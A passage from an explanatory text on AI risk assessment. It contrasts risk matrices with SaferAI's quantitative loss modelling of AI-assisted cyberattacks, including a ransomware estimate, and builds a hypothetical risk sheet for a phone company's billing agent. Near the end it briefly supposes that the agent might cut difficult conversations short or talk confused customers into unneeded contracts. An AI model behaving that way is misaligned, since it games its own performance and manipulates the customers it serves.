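Neither experiment compared ratings with real losses, and Sutherland and colleagues found hardly any earlier experiments on how people use matrices. Vatanpour and colleagues checked matrix ratings of infections against calculated risks, and Thomas and colleagues checked oil companies' matrices for internal contradictions. None of these studies shows whether organisations that use matrices lose less than those that don't. The case for scoring therefore rests mostly on its low cost and on evidence about simple formulas in other fields.

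### Estimating losses directly

Most developers of the largest AI models base their biggest decisions on capability thresholds rather than a weighted score. When a test shows that a model can do something dangerous, the company adds a prescribed set of safeguards. Murray and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, object that these thresholds measure what a model can do, not how much harm will follow, so nobody can tell whether the safeguards are enough. They propose estimating the harm in six steps.

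1. Choose scenarios. For cyberattacks, lists of attackers, targets and methods gave 560 combinations, which the team cut to a few representative ones using past cases and expert advice.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that somebody could estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose test results, such as scores on a hacking benchmark, that indicate how much an AI system could help.
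5. Ask experts what each quantity would become if attackers had an AI system that could complete a given benchmark task but nothing harder.
6. Draw a value for each quantity at random from the experts' ranges, multiply, and repeat many times to get a distribution for the yearly loss.

For deliberate attacks, the quantities in step 2 are the number of attackers (A), the attempts each makes in a year (N), the probability that an attempt succeeds (p) and the harm from each success (H):

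yearly loss = A × N × p × H

This is expected loss again, with the frequency split into parts that can be estimated from different evidence. Events can also prove such an estimate wrong, which they can't do with a rating of "high". If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and it doesn't rise, somebody has to revise the model. Regulators in other industries already set limits in this form. The US aviation authority requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

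#### The ransomware estimate

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine kinds of attack. One is ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. The attackers are gangs of about ten people who break in through flaws in public-facing software, and the victims are firms with 75 to 250 employees. The estimates without AI are:

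| Quantity | Low | Best | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The ransom figure allows for the roughly 70% of victims who refuse to pay. An attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, so the best estimates give 10 × 200 × 0.064, or 128 successful attacks a year. At about $0.8 million each, they cost $102 million.

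A reader who doubts the total can trace it back to its sources. The figure of ten gangs, for example, starts from an estimated 700 criminal groups. The researchers assume that about 200 of these are gangs of the right size, that 40% of those gangs attack firms of this size, that 40% of those attackers both steal and lock the victim's data, and that 29% of the gangs still left get in through software flaws. Their sources disagree widely about how many attackers both steal and lock data. In one source, 96% of ransomware cases involved data theft, and using that figure instead of 40% would give 22 gangs and more than double the loss. If two people using a matrix disagreed about this, they would see only that one had chosen "likely" and the other "possible".

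The researchers also compared their result with real payments. If everyone in the ransomware trade earned as much as the members of these gangs, victims worldwide would pay about $600 million a year in ransoms, which is fairly close to the actual 2024 total of $813 million. But this comparison checks only the income of each gang, and its result would be the same whether there were 10 gangs or 22.

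#### How wide the ranges are

For the same scenario with AI, the researchers had a language model play five cybersecurity experts. These simulated experts' estimates give the following yearly losses:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best public models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A model that solves the hardest benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

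In the first row, the high figure is about 200 times the low one. That range spans more than two levels of a scale with tenfold steps, so the model places the risk no more precisely than a decent matrix would. But the range also shows how imprecise the estimate is, which a single matrix cell doesn't.

The estimate of expected loss is useful for some decisions but not others. A safeguard that costs $1 million a year and halves the loss pays for itself if the expected loss is above $2 million, so it is worth buying anywhere in the range from $8.8 million to $1.7 billion. If the safeguard costs $50 million instead, it pays for itself only above $100 million, which is near the middle of the range on a log scale. The range is too wide to settle that decision, and the money might be better spent on finding out how many gangs there are.

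The ranges are wide because the success rates of the individual steps are multiplied together. The attack has nine steps that might fail. If they were all equally hard, an overall success rate of 6.4% would mean each step succeeds about 74% of the time. If that estimate were five percentage points too low for every step, the true overall rate would be nearly 12%.

#### Weak estimates

The experts, human or simulated, are another source of error. SaferAI's team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 estimates, twice, for the ransomware scenario alone. One expert estimated that attackers with AI would do only a third as well on one quantity as attackers without it, apparently after overlooking the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Experts whose estimates were further from the group average did not always give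 wider ranges, and the correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

For the other eight scenarios, the team relied on the simulated experts alone to estimate AI's effect. On ransomware, where the team also had human estimates, the simulated experts nearly matched the humans on probabilities but gave figures up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. The human experts expected much larger increases in total loss, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

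In the simulation, AI increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios but, oddly, reduced it in the other two. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also tended to replace wide, skewed ranges with narrow, symmetric ones, which lowers the average even if the estimate for a typical attack stays the same. The team does not yet recommend using its exact numbers for decisions.

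Ziosi and colleagues raise a more general worry, that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. They point out that some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to express as a number, and that there is no historical data on loss of control over an AI system. Their list of unsolved problems includes how to present such estimates in a usable form without hiding the uncertainty or the many ways harm could happen.

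Murray and colleagues tested whether an expert reviewer would notice invented numbers. They altered 3 of the 12 probabilities in a scenario, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer challenged all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and three altered probabilities.

#### The tail is still missing

The simulated experts gave ranges for averages, so their estimates imply a 5% chance that the average yearly loss is above the $1.7 billion in the table. This is not the same as a 5% chance of losing that much in a given year, because actual losses in any one year could be far higher or lower.

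The difference matters most for rare disasters. Suppose the insurer knew that its AI assistant had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $30 million leak. The range for the average annual loss would then shrink to a single figure, $30,000, which would not show that a $30 million loss was possible. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risks with fat tails, and recommend modelling those separately. An exceedance curve would do this, but experts find extreme losses hard to estimate.

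### Writing scenarios for underwriters

SaferAI's scenarios come mostly from attacks that have already happened. Murray and colleagues defend this for forecasts of the next 12 months because they think completely new attacks are likely to be a small part of the risk. Carpenter and colleagues, by contrast, are concerned that people tend to treat the worst event they know of as the worst that could happen. Their remedy, which they call "dark speculation", pairs written catastrophe scenarios with underwriters' estimates.

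The procedure runs in rounds. While the underwriters work on one story, they also keep track of real events and update their estimates for those. The agency that wrote the story then combines all the estimates, publishes them with the story, and writes another one. The model behind this is a standard one in insurance. If disasters of type k happen λₖ times a year on average, and each costs ξₖ on average, then

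expected yearly loss = λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂ + … + λₙξₙ

An estimate based only on past losses leaves out every type of loss that hasn't happened yet. Suppose a company has a $2 million outage every two years, and underwriters think an attack it has never experienced has a 1% chance each year of costing it $500 million. The expected loss from outages alone is $1 million a year. Including the attack raises it to $6 million.

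The US government's terrorism insurance programme shows how specific a scenario can be. Its 2024 request to insurers describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning, and gives the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. Insurers have to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. They can do this because they know which buildings and workers they insure near that corner.

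But the passage that Carpenter and colleagues quote covers only the losses from the bomb, not its probability, so it is a precedent for only half of the procedure. Estimating the probability is harder, because the detail that helps in estimating losses makes the probability difficult to interpret. An attack on that corner on that morning has almost no chance of happening. An insurer needs to know the chance of any attack of that general kind, and underwriters would have to agree on which attacks count before they could estimate it.

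Stories also can't cover what nobody imagines. An organisation can roughly estimate how many scenarios are missing by having two teams write their lists separately. If one team lists 20 scenarios, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both, then the second team has found half of the first team's scenarios. If it has also found half of all scenarios, there are about 30, and 5 are on neither list. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many turn up in the next catch. The true total is probably higher, because two teams with similar backgrounds will miss the same things.

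### A redesigned sheet for a customer-service agent

An ordinary company can't commission nine experts or a panel of underwriters for every chatbot, but it can borrow from their methods. A hypothetical phone company, for example, wants an AI agent to answer billing questions, correct charges and disconnect lines when customers ask. The agent would handle 400,000 conversations a year, and staff have checked 10,000 pilot conversations.

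The company's sheet starts with two gates, and the agent fails both because it can open any of 2 million customer records and permanently delete a phone number. The company fixes these problems before any scoring. The database now gives the agent only the logged-in customer's record, and a deleted number stays recoverable for 30 days.

Next come the everyday failures. Each frequency level on the sheet is a range of numbers, such as 10 to 100 a year, so a team without any data would still have to commit itself to a range. This team has a pilot, so it can enter actual figures. It enters two for each failure, a best estimate and the highest frequency that the pilot doesn't rule out. (For a failure that never happened in the pilot, the best estimate counts half an occurrence, which is a common convention.)

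| Failure | Cases in pilot | Best estimate per year | Highest not ruled out | Cost of each | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong charge | 50 | 2,000 | 2,500 | $15 | $30,000 to $38,000 |
| Details given to the wrong person | 1 | 40 | 190 | $1,000 | $40,000 to $190,000 |
| Line wrongly disconnected | 0 | 20 | 120 | $500 | $10,000 to $60,000 |

The weights in the fifth column are prices, so a manager can see that the company considers two wrongful disconnections as bad as one leak of a customer's details, and can object.

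#### Testing the prices

The company asks which safeguards are worth buying, instead of adding up the rows and finding the band for the total. A second identity check would cost $6,000 a year and prevent 60% of the cases in which the agent gives details to the wrong person. It pays for itself if the expected loss from those cases is above $10,000 a year. With 40 cases a year, that is $250 a case, a quarter of the price on the sheet, so the company can buy the check without agreeing on an exact price per case.

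The other safeguard is to have a member of staff approve every disconnection. This would cost $30,000 a year and prevent 90% of the wrongful ones, so it pays for itself above about $33,000. Here the answer depends on both the price and the frequency:

| Price of a wrongful disconnection | Loss at 20 a year | Loss at 120 a year |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | $5,000: not worth buying | $30,000: not worth buying |
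| $500 | $10,000: not worth buying | $60,000: worth buying |
| $2,000 | $40,000: worth buying | $240,000: worth buying |

At a price of $500, the company needs better evidence, and it can get it cheaply by launching with the approval step in place, so that staff see every disconnection the agent proposes. If the next 8,000 conversations, about a week's worth, produce no wrong disconnections, the highest loss not ruled out falls to the $33,000 cut-off and the company can drop the approval step. At a price of $2,000, it would need 62,000 conversations instead of 8,000, which would take about eight weeks.

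#### The worst-case line

The worst case has its own line and stays out of the other calculations. For this agent, it is the theft of all 2 million records. At $50 a record, that would cost $100 million, and the company couldn't survive a loss of more than $40 million. Its board will accept the risk of a ruinous loss only if it is below 1 in 1,000 a year. By the rule of three, showing from experience that the risk is this low would take 3,000 years without a theft.

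The company therefore limits the size of the loss. The database will stop the agent after 3,000 records in a day, which is well above its normal use of about 1,100. If staff take two days to notice a theft, the thief gets 6,000 records and the company loses $300,000.

A ruinous theft is now possible only if both the daily limit and the restriction to the logged-in customer's record fail. If each has a 2% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same year about once in 2,500 years, which is within the board's limit. But if one bad software update could switch off both, they might fail together as often as once in 50 years.

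#### Faults that remain

The worst-case line depends on the 2%, which is a guess. The assumption that the two controls fail independently would be more believable if different teams ran them, but nobody can test it properly without waiting for failures.

The prices are still value judgements that the company made on behalf of its customers. Someone who misses a hospital's call because of a wrongful disconnection might not accept $500 as the cost. The sheet lists the price, but customers probably won't read it.

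The sheet also omits any failure that nobody has thought of. The agent might, for example, learn to end difficult conversations early or talk confused customers into contracts they don't need. The company could ask a second team to list failures independently, and leave an empty row for failures found through complaints in the first months.

The numbers apply only to the agent the company tested, so whenever the supplier replaces the underlying model, the company will have to restore the approval step while it checks the new one.
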